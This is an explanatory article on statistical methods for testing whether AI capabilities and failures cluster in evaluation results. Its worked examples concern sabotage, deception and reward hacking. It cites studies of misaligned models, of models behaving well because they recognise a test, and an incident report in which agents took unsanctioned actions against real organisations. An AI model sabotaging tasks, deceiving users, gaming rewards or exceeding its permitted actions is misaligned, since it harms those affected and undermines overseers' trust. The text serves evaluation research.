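# Statistical tests for whether capabilities or failures cluster in AI model evaluations

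## What it means for capabilities or failures to cluster

Before and after releasing an AI model, developers and outside institutes run it through a collection of tests called an evaluation suite. Some tests check for dangerous capabilities, such as breaking into a computer network. Others check for failures, such as leaking a user's private data, or for misaligned acts, such as secretly sabotaging an assigned task. Here, "behaviour" means anything an evaluation scores as present or absent, or on a scale. Behaviours cluster when they occur together more often than they would by chance, and much of the difficulty in testing for clustering is defining "chance". The methods come largely from ecology and psychology, older fields whose data have the same structure. Ecologists record which species live at which sites, and psychologists record which people pass which mental tests.

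### The evaluation table

An evaluation table shows the results of a suite, with one row per model and one column per behaviour. The example below has six invented models and four failures. A 1 means evaluators observed the failure, and a 0 means they looked for it but did not find it. Reward hacking means gaming the measure of success instead of doing the task.

| Model | Sabotage | Deception | Privacy leak | Reward hacking | Row total |
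|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| B | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| C | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| D | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| E | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| F | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Column total | 3 | 3 | 4 | 2 | 12 |
| Base rate | 50% | 50% | 67% | 33% | |

A row total is the number of behaviours that one model shows, and a column total is the number of models that show one behaviour. Dividing a column total by the number of models gives that behaviour's base rate. Two behaviours co-occur when the same model shows both.

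Sabotage and privacy leaks co-occur in two models, A and B, which is the number expected from the base rates alone. Half of the models sabotage, so if privacy leaks were independent of sabotage, about half of the four leaking models, or two, would also sabotage. In general, the expected co-occurrence under independence is the product of the two column totals divided by the number of models. For sabotage and deception, this is 3 × 3 / 6 = 1.5, but they co-occur in 3 models.

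Common failures often occur in the same models even when they are unrelated. Petrova and Burden (2026), in *Pressure Reveals Character*, tested 24 models on 904 scenarios covering 37 behaviours. Seventeen models scored below 3.5 on a five-point scale for protecting privacy, and 14 were weak in scenarios that encourage a model to put commercial interests above the user's. At least seven models must have both weaknesses, because 17 and 14 add up to seven more than 24. We would expect about ten if the weaknesses were independent, so finding ten would not be evidence of clustering.

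### A null model and a shuffle by hand

Behaviours cluster when they co-occur more than a stated null model predicts. A null model specifies how the table would arise if the behaviours had no link of the kind in question. For sabotage and deception, the simplest null model is that the three deception marks were equally likely to fall on any three of the six AI models. The analyst also needs a test statistic, a single number that increases with clustering. The co-occurrence count works here, and its observed value is 3.

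This example is small enough to work by hand. Leave the sabotage marks on A, B and C, and move the three deception marks around. There are 20 ways to choose three models out of six:

| Models that receive the deception marks | Arrangements | Co-occurrence with sabotage |
|---|---|---|
| A, B and C | 1 | 3 |
| Two of A, B, C and one of D, E, F | 9 | 2 |
| One of A, B, C and two of D, E, F | 9 | 1 |
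| D, E and F | 1 | 0 |

Only one arrangement in 20 reaches the observed overlap, so the p-value is 1/20, or 0.05. A p-value is the probability, under the null model, of a test statistic at least as large as the observed one, not the probability that the null model is true. Comparing a table with shuffled copies of itself is called a permutation test.

Larger tables have too many arrangements to list, so analysts draw a random sample. In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (2026), researchers scored 13 OpenAI models on 33 alignment evaluations and computed the rank correlation for every pair of evaluations. A rank correlation runs from −1 to 1 and is positive when models that rank high on one evaluation tend to rank high on the other. The average was 0.107. The researchers then shuffled each evaluation's scores across the 13 models, recomputed the average,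 and repeated this 10,000 times. The middle 95% of the shuffled averages lay between −0.019 and 0.029. The observed average is therefore unlikely to be due to chance, although the correlation is weak.

The hypothesis under test depends entirely on how the analyst randomises the data, as *Unmasking structural patterns in incidence matrices* (2019) explains for ecological tables. Both examples above use a column shuffle, which reorders each column separately. This keeps the base rates but scrambles the row totals, so it treats models A and F as interchangeable even though A failed every test and F failed none. A small p-value from a column shuffle may therefore mean that sabotage and deception have some specific connection, or only that certain models fail at most things.

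Analysts usually fix a threshold in advance and report clustering when the p-value is at or below it. The usual threshold is 0.05, which *Using null models to infer microbial co-occurrence networks* (2017) calls arbitrary. The threshold caps the false-positive rate, which is how often a test reports clustering when the null model is true. This cap applies to each test separately, so an analyst who tested all 666 pairs in a suite of 37 behaviours at 0.05 could expect up to 33 false positives even if no behaviours were linked.

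Power is the chance that a test detects clustering of a given size when it exists, and it is low in small tables. With six models and three cases of each failure, only complete overlap gives a p-value as low as 0.05. If sabotage multiplied the odds of deception by ten, enough to raise a 25% chance to 77%, tables with these column totals would show complete overlap only about 50% of the time, which is the test's power. With five models and two cases of each failure, there are only ten arrangements, so the smallest possible p-value is 0.10 and a test at the 0.05 threshold cannot detect a link of any strength. Evaluation tables with 13 or 24 rows give more power, but a non-significant result from one of them is often weak evidence that two behaviours are unrelated.

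### Four claims that share one word

Researchers use "clustering" for at least four claims about evaluation results, which differ in their unit of observation (what counts as one data point).

| Claim | Unit of observation | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Two behaviours occur together | The model | Models with one behaviour have the other more often than the null model predicts |
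| Many behaviours share a general factor | The model, scored on the whole suite | Most scores rise and fall together along a single dimension |
| Behaviours fall into distinct groups | The behaviour, described by its scores across models | Links are stronger within groups than between them |
| Failures concentrate on certain questions or runs | The question, or the run (one attempt by one model at a task) | A few questions or runs hold more of the failures than the null model predicts |

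Two failures can be strongly associated even when there is no general factor. In the invented table, sabotage and deception always occur together, yet each co-occurs with privacy leaks and with reward hacking exactly as often as the base rates predict. A particular pair can also be negatively correlated when there is a general factor. Petrova and Burden found that 95.3% of the correlations between their 37 behaviours were positive and that a single dimension captured 60.2% of the variance in scores. But scores on self-preservation, which concerns a model's response to shutdown or modification, had a correlation of −0.260 with scores on rejecting malicious system prompts.

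A general factor is easy to confuse with groups because both produce many positive correlations. But if one dimension drives all the scores, behaviours correlate across the whole suite and may not divide into groups. Petrova and Burden sorted their behaviours into six categories to make the results easier to read. Four of the five highest correlations they list are between behaviours in different categories. The highest, 0.936, is between boundary erosion, which they put under non-manipulation, and deception, which they put under honesty. Behaviours in the same category can also lack a strong correlation. In the study of 13 OpenAI models, EvilGenie and School of Reward Hacks both measure reward hacking, but their scores did not correlate strongly. Groups can also exist without a general factor, for example if hacking skills correlated with each other and dishonest acts correlated with each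 other, but the two sets were unrelated.

Testing whether failures cluster in particular runs requires a record of what happened in each run. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, ran seven models through a cybersecurity exercise, for 122 runs in all. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) lists 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations, all of them in 10 of the runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5, which accounted for 43 runs, took 17 of the actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. AISI wrote that the cases "clustered into a few connected behaviours", and traced most of them to one sustained line of activity by one agent. The record shows that the actions were concentrated in a few runs, but because only two models took any, it cannot show whether models prone to one kind of misconduct are also prone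 to another.

The reverse inference also fails, because two failures can occur in the same model without occurring in the same run. Model A in the invented table has a 1 for sabotage and a 1 for deception, but it may have sabotaged a task in its third run and deceived a user in its fortieth. Once an evaluator collapses the runs into one row per model, the table no longer shows whether the two failures ever happened in the same run.

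### Why the answer matters

Suppose two failures each occur in 10% of deployments. If they are independent, meaning that the occurrence of one doesn't change the chance of the other, the chance of both is 0.1 × 0.1, or 1%. If they always occur together, the chance of both is 10%, which is the maximum because each failure occurs in only 10% of deployments.

| | Independent | Coincide half the time | Always coincide |
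|---|---|---|---|
| Both failures occur | 1% | 5% | 10% |
| The other failure occurs, given that one has | 10% | 50% | 100% |
| At least one failure occurs | 19% | 15% | 10% |

Multiplying the separate risks can therefore understate the joint risk by a factor of ten, even with only two failures. The middle row shows why evaluators care about warning signs. If failures cluster, finding one justifies searching for more, whereas if they are independent, the probability of the other stays at 10%.

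The bottom row moves in the opposite direction, so clustering makes trouble rarer but more severe. Whether that is worse overall depends on how the damage combines. If each failure causes one unit of damage and the damage adds up, the expected loss is 0.2 units in every column. If one failure alone causes one unit but the two together cause 100, because the deception hides the sabotage until it is too late, the expected loss is 1.18 units under independence and 10 units when the failures always coincide. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) makes the same point more generally: calculating an expected total loss requires the joint distribution, which gives a probability to every combination of failures. It also notes that failures can coincide through a shared cause without one causing another. Clustering in a table is therefore evidence about the joint distribution, but it doesn't show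 why the failures coincide.

The gap widens quickly as the number of risks grows. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, consider ten safeguards that each fail with probability 0.1, where disaster requires all ten to fail. The probability of disaster is 0.0000000001 if the failures are independent and 0.1 if they are perfectly correlated, in which case the last nine safeguards add no protection.

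Petrova and Burden suggest that if behaviours cluster, a few well-chosen ones might stand in for many, which would reduce the work of evaluation and might help to predict failures that nobody has tested for. The evidence for this is mixed. In the OpenAI model set, researchers left out one evaluation at a time and predicted its scores from the main dimension of the others. The predictions had an average rank correlation of 0.288 with the real scores. This is clearly better than shuffled data would give, but it accounts for only about 8% of the variation in ranks, which is a poor basis for dropping a test. Petrova and Burden also acknowledge that their pattern may exist because developers apply similar training to many behaviours. If so, a stand-in that works for today's models could stop working when a developer trains differently.

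### Clustered standard errors

Evaluation researchers also speak of clustering in a separate, purely technical sense. A standard error measures how much an average score would typically vary if evaluators drew a fresh set of questions, and the usual formula assumes that they draw each question independently. Many tests break that assumption. A reading-comprehension test may put several questions about one passage, and a model that misreads the passage is likely to miss several of them. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends clustered standard errors for such tests:

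SE²(clustered) = SE² + (1/n²) × Σ (sᵢ − s̄)(sⱼ − s̄)

Here n is the number of questions, s̄ is the average score, and the sum runs over all ordered pairs of different questions i and j that belong to the same passage. When scores on the same passage tend to be above or below average together, the products are mostly positive and the standard error grows. On DROP, a reading-comprehension test, Miller found that the standard error rose from 0.44 to 1.34 percentage points, which widens a 95% confidence interval from about ±0.9 to ±2.6 points. On RACE-H, also a reading-comprehension test, it rose only from 0.46 to 0.51 points. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing language-model evaluations, implements this kind of calculation.

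The groups in Miller's formula come from the design of the test, so the evaluator knows them before looking at any results. The evaluator wants to estimate one model's average score, and the correction changes only the precision claimed for that estimate. An evaluator could report a correct clustered standard error for every score in an evaluation table and still not know whether the models that sabotage are the ones that deceive.

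## Testing whether two behaviours occur together

For a single pair of behaviours, a formula counts the outcomes of every possible shuffle of the evaluation table, so an analyst does not need to shuffle it thousands of times. Suppose evaluators test 20 models for two dangerous capabilities. Eight models have capability A, six have capability B, and five have both.

| | Has B | Lacks B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
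| Has A | 5 | 3 | 8 |
| Lacks A | 1 | 11 | 12 |
| Total | 6 | 14 | 20 |

### Fisher's exact test

If the capabilities are independent, the expected co-occurrence is 6 × 8/20 = 2.4, less than half of what the evaluators observed. To see how often chance alone produces an overlap of five or more, leave the A marks where they are and place the six B marks at random on the 20 models. There are 38,760 ways to do this. For an overlap of exactly five, five B marks must land on the eight models with A (56 ways) and the sixth on one of the other 12 models (12 ways), which makes 56 × 12 = 672 arrangements. In general, the probability of an overlap of k is

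P(k) = C(a, k) × C(n − a, b − k) / C(n, b)

Here n is the number of models, a and b are the two column totals, and C(n, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from n. This is the hypergeometric distribution.

| Overlap | Arrangements | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 924 | 2.4% |
| 1 | 6,336 | 16.3% |
| 2 | 13,860 | 35.8% |
| 3 | 12,320 | 31.8% |
| 4 | 4,620 | 11.9% |
| 5 | 672 | 1.7% |
| 6 | 28 | 0.07% |

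The last two rows add up to 700 arrangements, so the p-value is 700/38,760, or 0.018. This procedure is called Fisher's exact test. Shuffling the sabotage and deception marks by hand across six models was the same test on a smaller table.

This p-value is one-sided because clustering means more co-occurrence than expected. An analyst who would also report an unusually small overlap needs a two-sided p-value, which is commonly calculated in one of two ways. Gutknecht and Wibral (2023), in *Significant subgraph mining for neural network inference with multiple comparisons correction*, double the smaller one-sided value, which would give 0.036 here. Some software instead adds up the probabilities of every overlap that is no more probable than the observed one. An overlap of zero is more probable than an overlap of five, so this method leaves the p-value at 0.018. The chi-squared test, a common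 shortcut for large tables, gives 0.0096, which overstates the evidence because the test's approximation is poor when expected counts are as low as 2.4.

Overlaps are whole numbers, so the actual false-positive rate of Fisher's test is usually below the chosen threshold. An overlap of four has a p-value of 0.137, so only an overlap of five or six is significant at 0.05, and the actual false-positive rate is 1.8%. The test also treats the number of models showing each behaviour as fixed, although evaluators do not set these totals in advance. Barnard's test and Boschloo's test let a total vary, and Boschloo's is always at least as powerful as Fisher's. Defenders of Fisher's approach reply that the totals alone contain almost no information about whether the behaviours are linked.

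*A better index for analysis of co-occurrence and similarity* (Mainali, Slud and colleagues, 2022) lists the assumptions behind the hypergeometric distribution in ecology, where rows are sites and columns are species. Each site is equally likely to receive a given species, the species settle independently, the totals are fixed, and observers make no errors. The first assumption, which every column shuffle shares, is the least plausible for AI models, so splitting the same 20 models by general capability can change the test's result.

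### Measuring the strength of a link

A p-value depends on the number of models as well as the strength of the link. If evaluators doubled every count in the example, so that 10 of 40 models had both capabilities, the p-value would fall from 0.018 to 0.0004 even though the proportions stayed the same. Analysts therefore report an effect size alongside the p-value.

The most familiar effect size is phi, which is the ordinary correlation coefficient applied to zeros and ones. Call the four counts in the table "both", "A only", "B only" and "neither":

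phi = (both × neither − A only × B only) / √(product of the four totals)

In the example, phi is (5 × 11 − 3 × 1) / √(8 × 12 × 6 × 14) = 0.58. Phi can reach 1 only when the models with A are exactly the models with B, which is impossible here because eight models have A and six have B. Even if all six models with B also had A, phi would be only 0.80, so 0.58 is closer to the maximum than it would be on a scale that ends at 1. If p is the larger base rate and q the smaller, the maximum is √(q(1 − p) / (p(1 − q))), a bound that *Network constraints on the mixing patterns of binary node metadata* (2019) derives for networks.

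Phi's maximum can be much lower than 1. Pohle, Dimitriadis and Wermuth (2024), in *Measuring Dependence between Events*, use records from a smallpox epidemic in Leicester in 1892–93. Two of 199 vaccinated patients died, compared with 19 of 158 unvaccinated patients. Phi is only 0.23, which most readers would call weak, but it could not have exceeded 0.28 because most patients in both groups recovered.

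| Effect size | 20 models | Smallpox |
|---|---|---|
| Phi | 0.58 | 0.23 |
| Maximum phi for these totals | 0.80 | 0.28 |
| Cole's coefficient | 0.72 | 0.83 |
| Odds ratio | 18.3 | 13.5 |
| Yule's Q | 0.90 | 0.86 |
| Tetrachoric correlation | 0.81 | 0.61 |

When a link is positive, Cole's coefficient is the observed overlap minus the expected overlap, divided by the largest value this difference could take given the totals. For the 20 models, this is (5 − 2.4) / (6 − 2.4) = 0.72. Pohle and colleagues recommend Cole's coefficient and Yule's Q over phi, but note that phi measures how close two events are to being the same event. Phi is therefore useful for deciding whether one evaluation could replace another, since the replacement should flag the same models, not just a subset of them.

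The odds ratio also avoids the ceiling. The odds of having B are 5 to 3 among models with A and 1 to 11 among models without A. Dividing the first by the second gives an odds ratio of 18.3, where 1 would mean no link. If the suite had included ten times as many models without A, and one in 12 of them still had B, phi would drop from 0.58 to 0.41 but the odds ratio would still be 18.3. Yule's Q rescales the odds ratio to run from −1 to 1, using the formula (odds ratio − 1) / (odds ratio + 1).

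The odds ratio is stable across base rates but can be imprecise. For the 20 models, its exact 95% confidence interval runs from about 1.1 to 943, so the data rule out little except the absence of a link. Rare failures often leave one of the four counts at zero, which makes the odds ratio either zero or infinite. Some software prints 15.2 instead of 18.3 for this table because it estimates the odds ratio with the totals held fixed. Mainali and colleagues use the logarithm of this second estimate.

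The tetrachoric correlation treats each capability as a hidden continuous score that evaluators have cut into "present" and "absent". It assumes that the two hidden scores follow a joint normal distribution and estimates the correlation between them. The result, 0.81 for the 20 models, is on the usual correlation scale and does not have phi's ceiling. But the normality assumption can't be tested with a single pair of capabilities, because two cutoffs and a correlation can be chosen to fit any four counts perfectly. The assumption is more plausible for a skill that improves gradually than for an act that a model either commits or does not.

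Measures that ignore the models with neither behaviour are even less reliable. Jaccard's index divides the number of models with both behaviours by the number with at least one. If two behaviours each appear in 4 of 20 models and overlap in 3, the index is 3/5, or 0.6, and the overlap is almost four times the 0.8 models expected by chance. If each appears in 16 models and they overlap in 12, the index is again 0.6, but 12 is the smallest overlap possible. *CooccurrenceAffinity*, a software package for Mainali and colleagues' measure, addresses this problem. When that team reanalysed plant records from 16 Italian islands with the log odds ratio instead of Jaccard's index, the relationship between island size and plant community stability reversed.

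### Graded scores

Many evaluations produce scores instead of yes-or-no results. In *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment* (2026), for example, a language model graded outputs from 1 (completely harmless) to 5 (overtly harmful). For two graded behaviours, the natural test statistic is a rank correlation, with a p-value from a column shuffle, as in the study of 13 OpenAI models. The most common version, Spearman's, is an ordinary correlation between the two sets of ranks, where tied models are each given the average of their ranks. Ranks are a sensible default because nobody knows whether the step from 1 to 2 on a harm scale is as large as the step from 4 to 5.

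Researchers often use a threshold to turn graded scores into categories. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026), a study of models that became misaligned through fine-tuning, counts a response as misaligned if a judge scores it below 30 for alignment and at least 70 for coherence. A threshold like this groups an alignment score of 29 with a score of 2 rather than with a score of 31.

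Converting scores to pass/fail labels can raise the p-value even though the models' behaviour is the same. Suppose six models rank in the same order on sabotage and deception. Only one of the 720 possible orderings matches perfectly, so the p-value is 1/720, or 0.0014. If the analyst instead labels the top three models on each scale as failures, the failures overlap completely, but the p-value is 1/20, or 0.05. If only the top model on each scale is labelled a failure, it is 1/6, or 0.17.

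The loss persists in larger suites. If scores are normally distributed and only weakly correlated, splitting both at the median loses about 60% of the information, so 20 models give roughly the power of eight with uncut scores. Splitting both so that only 10% of models count as failures on each loses about 88%. Rank correlation on the uncut scores loses only about 9%. Once the scores are binary, rank correlation recovers nothing, because Spearman's coefficient then equals phi.

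A cutoff still makes sense when it marks a real boundary, such as whether an agent completed an attack. The analyst should choose it before seeing the results, because trying several cutoffs and keeping the one with the most striking result increases the false-positive rate.

### Rare failures and many pairs

Suppose two failures each appear in 2 of 20 models, and both appear in the same two. There are 190 ways to choose two models from 20, so the p-value is 1/190, or about 0.005. This is the lowest p-value possible with these counts, and it would pass the 0.05 threshold if this were the only pair tested.

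A suite with ten behaviours, however, has 45 pairs, and testing each at 0.05 could produce about two false positives by chance. The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, giving 0.05/45 = 0.0011. This keeps the probability of at least one false positive, called the family-wise error rate, at or below 5%. Two failures that each appear in two models cannot meet this threshold, because their smallest possible p-value is 0.005.

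| Models with each failure, out of 20 | Smallest possible p-value | Can pass at 0.05? | Can pass at 0.0011? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | 0.05 | Yes | No |
| 2 and 2 | 0.0053 | Yes | No |
| 2 and 5 | 0.053 | No | No |
| 3 and 3 | 0.0009 | Yes | Yes |
| 6 and 8 | 0.0007 | Yes | Yes |

Unequal totals make significance harder to reach. If one failure appears in two models and the other in five, both models with the rarer failure will also have the more common one by chance in 10 of 190 arrangements. Larger suites need more cases because testing more pairs lowers the Bonferroni threshold. For the 666 pairs in Petrova and Burden's suite, the threshold would be 0.000075. With their 24 models, two failures that each appeared in four models could not meet it even if they overlapped completely.

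Other exact tests have the same limit. *Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026) compared ways of predicting model behaviour, and some comparisons included so few models that the permutation test could not give a p-value below 0.062. For those comparisons, the paper relied mainly on confidence intervals.

### Correcting for many tests

The simplest remedy is to test fewer pairs. An evaluator who has reason to suspect a link between sabotage and deception can name that pair before running the suite and test it alone at 0.05. Results for the other 44 pairs are then exploratory and need confirmation on new models.

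If all 45 pairs matter, the analyst can still avoid correcting for pairs that could never pass. Tarone's correction, which Gutknecht and Wibral describe, calculates each pair's smallest possible p-value from the column totals. It then divides the threshold by the smallest number k for which at most k pairs could pass the divided threshold. Suppose that six of the ten behaviours appear in six models each and the other four appear in two models each. Only the 15 pairs among the six common behaviours can pass, so Tarone's threshold is 0.05/15, or 0.0033. Two common behaviours that overlap in five of their six models have a p-value of 0.0022, which passes, whereas under Bonferroni they would have to overlap in all six.

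The maximum-statistic correction sets the significance threshold from the data. The analyst shuffles every column, computes the test statistic for all 45 pairs, and records only the largest. After thousands of shuffles, the 95th percentile of these maxima becomes the threshold for every pair. This works because at least one statistic exceeds a threshold exactly when the largest one does, as *Large-scale directed network inference with multivariate transfer entropy and hierarchical statistical testing* explains. *PERMUTOOLS*, a package for permutation tests, offers the method as a less conservative alternative to Bonferroni.

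The largest possible phi depends on the base rates of the two behaviours, so the analyst should record the smallest p-value in each shuffle instead of the largest phi. Peter Westfall and Stanley Young developed this method, and Gutknecht and Wibral use it. In the suite just described, two rare behaviours that always occur together get a corrected p-value of about 0.06, compared with 0.24 under the Bonferroni correction.

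The shuffle removes every link in the table at once, which limits what the correction guarantees. *gammaMAXT*, which describes a fast version of the method for genetics, reports that the correction always controls false positives when no links exist. If some links are real, the guarantee for the remaining pairs also requires subset pivotality, meaning that real links elsewhere do not alter the joint distribution of the unlinked pairs' p-values. This condition can fail here because pairs share behaviours. If deception and sabotage are linked, their separate overlaps with privacy leaks will tend to rise and fall together, but the shuffle removes that pattern. A significant maximum is therefore firm evidence that the column-shuffle null is false, and somewhat weaker evidence about which pairs are responsible.

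The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure instead controls the false discovery rate, the expected share of reported links that are false. The analyst sorts the m p-values from smallest to largest and finds the last one that is no greater than its rank times 0.05/m. That pair and all those before it count as discoveries. With 45 pairs, the limits are 0.0011 for the first, 0.0022 for the second, and 0.0056 for the fifth. Two failures that share the same two models have a p-value of 0.0053, so they would pass if four other pairs had smaller p-values.

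| Method | Overlap of 5, both in 6 models (p = 0.0022) | Overlap of 2, both in 2 models (p = 0.0053) |
|---|---|---|
| Bonferroni | Fails | Cannot pass |
| Tarone | Passes | Cannot pass |
| Smallest p-value in each shuffle | Passes, corrected p about 0.03 | Narrowly fails, corrected p about 0.06 |
| Benjamini–Hochberg | Passes if one other pair has a smaller p-value | Passes if four other pairs have smaller p-values |

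Benjamini–Hochberg suits a search for candidates to investigate further, where a few false leads are tolerable. A claim that a particular pair of dangerous capabilities occur together needs control of the family-wise error rate. The standard proof for Benjamini–Hochberg assumes that the tests are independent or positively dependent in a certain sense, which may not hold when pairs share behaviours. A stricter version is valid under any dependence, but for 45 tests it divides every p-value limit by about 4.4.

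### Computing power before running a suite

Evaluators can check whether a suite is large enough before running it. They choose the number of models, the base rates they expect, and the weakest association they want to detect. Suppose they expect base rates of 40% for A and 30% for B, and want to detect an odds ratio of 10. At that odds ratio, B would appear in 57% of models with A and 12% of models without it.

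The simulation then generates a suite of 20 models, giving each model A with probability 0.40, then B with probability 0.57 if it has A and 0.12 if it doesn't. It applies the planned test, including any correction for multiple testing, and records whether the pair passes. The power is estimated as the share of 10,000 simulated suites in which the pair passes, with a standard error of at most half a percentage point. If the plan is to test all 45 pairs, the simulation must generate all ten behaviours, because the maximum-statistic and Benjamini–Hochberg corrections depend on the data for the other behaviours.

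For one pair with fixed column totals, the power has an exact formula. Mainali and colleagues multiply the number of arrangements at each overlap k by the odds ratio to the power k, then divide by the new sum to turn the results into probabilities. With an odds ratio of 10, this gives:

| Models tested | Models with each behaviour | Power at 0.05 | Power at 0.0011 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 2 and 2 | 16% | 0% |
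| 20 | 8 and 6 | 61% | 18% |
| 40 | 4 and 4 | 61% | 1% |
| 40 | 16 and 12 | 92% | 44% |

With 20 models and a Bonferroni correction across all pairs, a test would usually miss a link as strong as an odds ratio of 10, even when both behaviours are common. Doubling the number of models helps a great deal for a single planned test, but barely at all for rare failures under Bonferroni. Simulation also accounts for the chance that a failure never appears in the sample, which calculations with fixed totals leave out. A failure that occurs in 10% of models has a 12% chance of appearing in none of the 20 tested.

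### Floor and ceiling effects

A behaviour that no model shows is at the floor, and one that every model shows is at the ceiling. Neither provides any information about co-occurrence. If no model has capability B, its overlap with A is zero in every shuffle. If all 20 models have B, the overlap is always eight, the number of models with A. In both cases, the observed overlap equals the expected overlap, so the p-value is 1. *smartcor* (2026), a package that selects correlation measures, notes that phi is undefined for these pairs because its formula divides zero by zero. Software that fills in a zero instead makes the behaviours look independent when the data can't show whether they are.

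Analysts should remove such columns before counting tests. Removing them does not bias the results, because the decision depends only on the column totals, not on which behaviours overlap. If three of ten behaviours are at the floor, 21 pairs remain and the Bonferroni threshold rises from 0.0011 to 0.0024.

Floor effects are common in recent evaluations. Blandfort and Pawar measured nine kinds of behaviour in 12 model configurations and checked whether predictions of each model's behaviour matched how its rates varied across test conditions. They dropped nine of the 108 combinations of configuration and behaviour because the model never showed the behaviour in any test condition, which left no variation to correlate. For example, Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.5 took no misaligned action in 24 agentic conditions with 20 samples each.

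If the samples are independent, zero occurrences in 480 samples is compatible at the 95% level with an average rate of up to 0.6%, so the behaviour may still be present. Blandfort and Pawar also warn that a model may behave well because it recognises the evaluation. More samples, more tempting scenarios or a graded score may raise a behaviour's measured score above zero, and harder tasks can bring a capability's score below the maximum.

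## When general capability makes behaviours look linked

Capabilities A and B overlapped in more of the 20 models than expected from a column shuffle (Fisher's exact test, p = 0.018). Suppose the evaluators rank the same models by general capability, using benchmarks that test neither A nor B, and compare the top ten with the bottom ten.

| | Models | Have A | Have B | Have both | Expected to have both |
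|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stronger models | 10 | 7 | 6 | 5 | 4.2 |
| Weaker models | 10 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| All models, ignoring capability | 20 | 8 | 6 | 5 | 2.4 |

If A and B were unrelated among models of similar capability, we would expect 7 × 6/10 = 4.2 of the stronger models to have both, and none of the weaker ones. The observed overlap of five is barely above that. The original expectation of 2.4 was too low because it was calculated as if every model were equally likely to have B, when only stronger models had it. The gap in general capability accounts for 1.8 of the 2.6 extra overlaps in the first test.

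Two behaviours can look linked because a third variable raises the chance of both, which statisticians call confounding. For dangerous capabilities, the obvious candidate is general capability, since a model that can't write working code will fail both at breaking into a network and at copying itself to another server. A null model of conditional independence accounts for this by assuming that the two behaviours are unrelated among models with the same general capability.

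### Testing within capability groups

The most direct remedy is to divide the models into groups of similar capability, called strata, shuffle the B marks only within each stratum, and add up the overlaps. In the example, only the stronger ten matter, because the weaker ten have no B marks to move. There are 210 ways to place six marks on ten models. The overlap is five in 63 of them and six in 7, so the p-value is 70/210, or 0.33.

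With several strata, the probability of a particular set of overlaps is the product of one hypergeometric probability per stratum:

P(k₁, k₂, …) = Π C(aₛ, kₛ) × C(nₛ − aₛ, bₛ − kₛ) / C(nₛ, bₛ)

Here stratum s has nₛ models, of which aₛ have A, bₛ have B and kₛ have both. The p-value is the probability that the overlaps kₛ add up to at least the observed total. Pooling the strata can reveal a link that no single stratum could. Suppose two strata of ten models each have five models with A, five with B and four with both. Either stratum alone gives a p-value of 0.10, but together they give 0.014.

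The Cochran–Mantel–Haenszel test approximates this calculation for larger tables. It compares the following statistic with a chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom:

CMH = [Σ (kₛ − aₛbₛ/nₛ)]² / Σ [aₛ(nₛ − aₛ)bₛ(nₛ − bₛ) / (nₛ²(nₛ − 1))]

For the 20 models, this is 0.8²/0.56 = 1.14, which gives a one-sided p-value of 0.14. That is well below the exact 0.33, because the approximation treats a whole-number overlap as if it were continuous. A standard correction, which subtracts 0.5 from the difference before squaring it, gives a p-value of 0.34. The exact version is the better choice for tables this small. Both versions assume that any link runs in the same direction in every stratum, since opposite links can cancel each other out.

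A p-value of 0.33 doesn't show that A and B are unrelated. The matching effect size is the Mantel–Haenszel odds ratio, which pools the strata:

Σ (both × neither / n) / Σ (A only × B only / n)

The odds ratio equals 5 here, down from 18.3 before the split but still far from 1. The exact 95% confidence interval runs from 0.14 to about 350. Among the ten stronger models, only a complete overlap could have passed the 0.05 threshold, and even a true odds ratio of 10 would produce one only 49% of the time. The split shows that the original evidence was weak, and ten informative models are too few to conclude more.

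The top ten models still differ in capability, so some confounding remains within that group. Narrower strata remove more of it but leave fewer marks to shuffle, and a stratum with only one model contributes nothing to the test.

### Adjusting for a capability index

Partial correlation avoids the cutoffs by using a continuous capability score. If r_AB is the correlation between A and B, and r_AC and r_BC are their correlations with capability C, then

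r_AB·C = (r_AB − r_AC × r_BC) / √((1 − r_AC²)(1 − r_BC²))

The product r_AC × r_BC is the correlation that capability alone would produce. Two skills that each correlate at 0.9 with general capability will correlate at 0.81 with each other if they have nothing else in common, so a correlation of 0.8 between hacking and biology scores would be no evidence of a specific link. In the 20-model example, where C is 1 for stronger models and 0 for weaker ones, controlling for C lowers the correlation from 0.58 to 0.30.

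In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) rank the models on two behaviours and on capability, regress each behaviour's ranks on the capability ranks, and compute the rank correlation between the two sets of residuals. They get a p-value by shuffling one set of residuals 99,999 times.

Regression does the same job and can adjust for several variables at once, such as capability and release date. For yes-or-no behaviours, the usual choice is logistic regression:

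log odds of B = β₀ + β₁A + β₂C

The coefficient of interest is β₁, since e^β₁ is the odds ratio between A and B at a fixed level of capability. With the strong/weak split as C, the odds ratio is again 5. But β₂ has no finite estimate, because no weaker model has B. This is common in small evaluation tables, and exact or penalised logistic regression can handle it.

The index should come from outside the evaluation table. If evaluators instead grouped models by how many of A and B they had, A and B would never occur together in the group with exactly one, so the adjustment itself would create a perfect negative link. One candidate is the Epoch Capabilities Index, in which the research organisation Epoch AI combines 41 benchmarks into a single scale that gives more credit for success on harder ones. Even an outside index can overlap with the behaviours. Epoch AI's benchmark data include tests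 of software engineering and computer use, so adjusting a hacking score for an index built on them may remove some of the hacking skill the score is meant to measure.

Adjusting for an imperfect index of capability also removes only part of the confounding. Suppose that behaviours A and B each correlate at 0.8 with true capability and have no other link, so they correlate at 0.64 with each other. Adjusting for a perfect index would reduce this to zero. With an index that correlates at 0.9 with true capability, the partial correlation is still 0.25, and with one that correlates at 0.6, it is 0.53. Either value would be statistically significant in a large enough sample.

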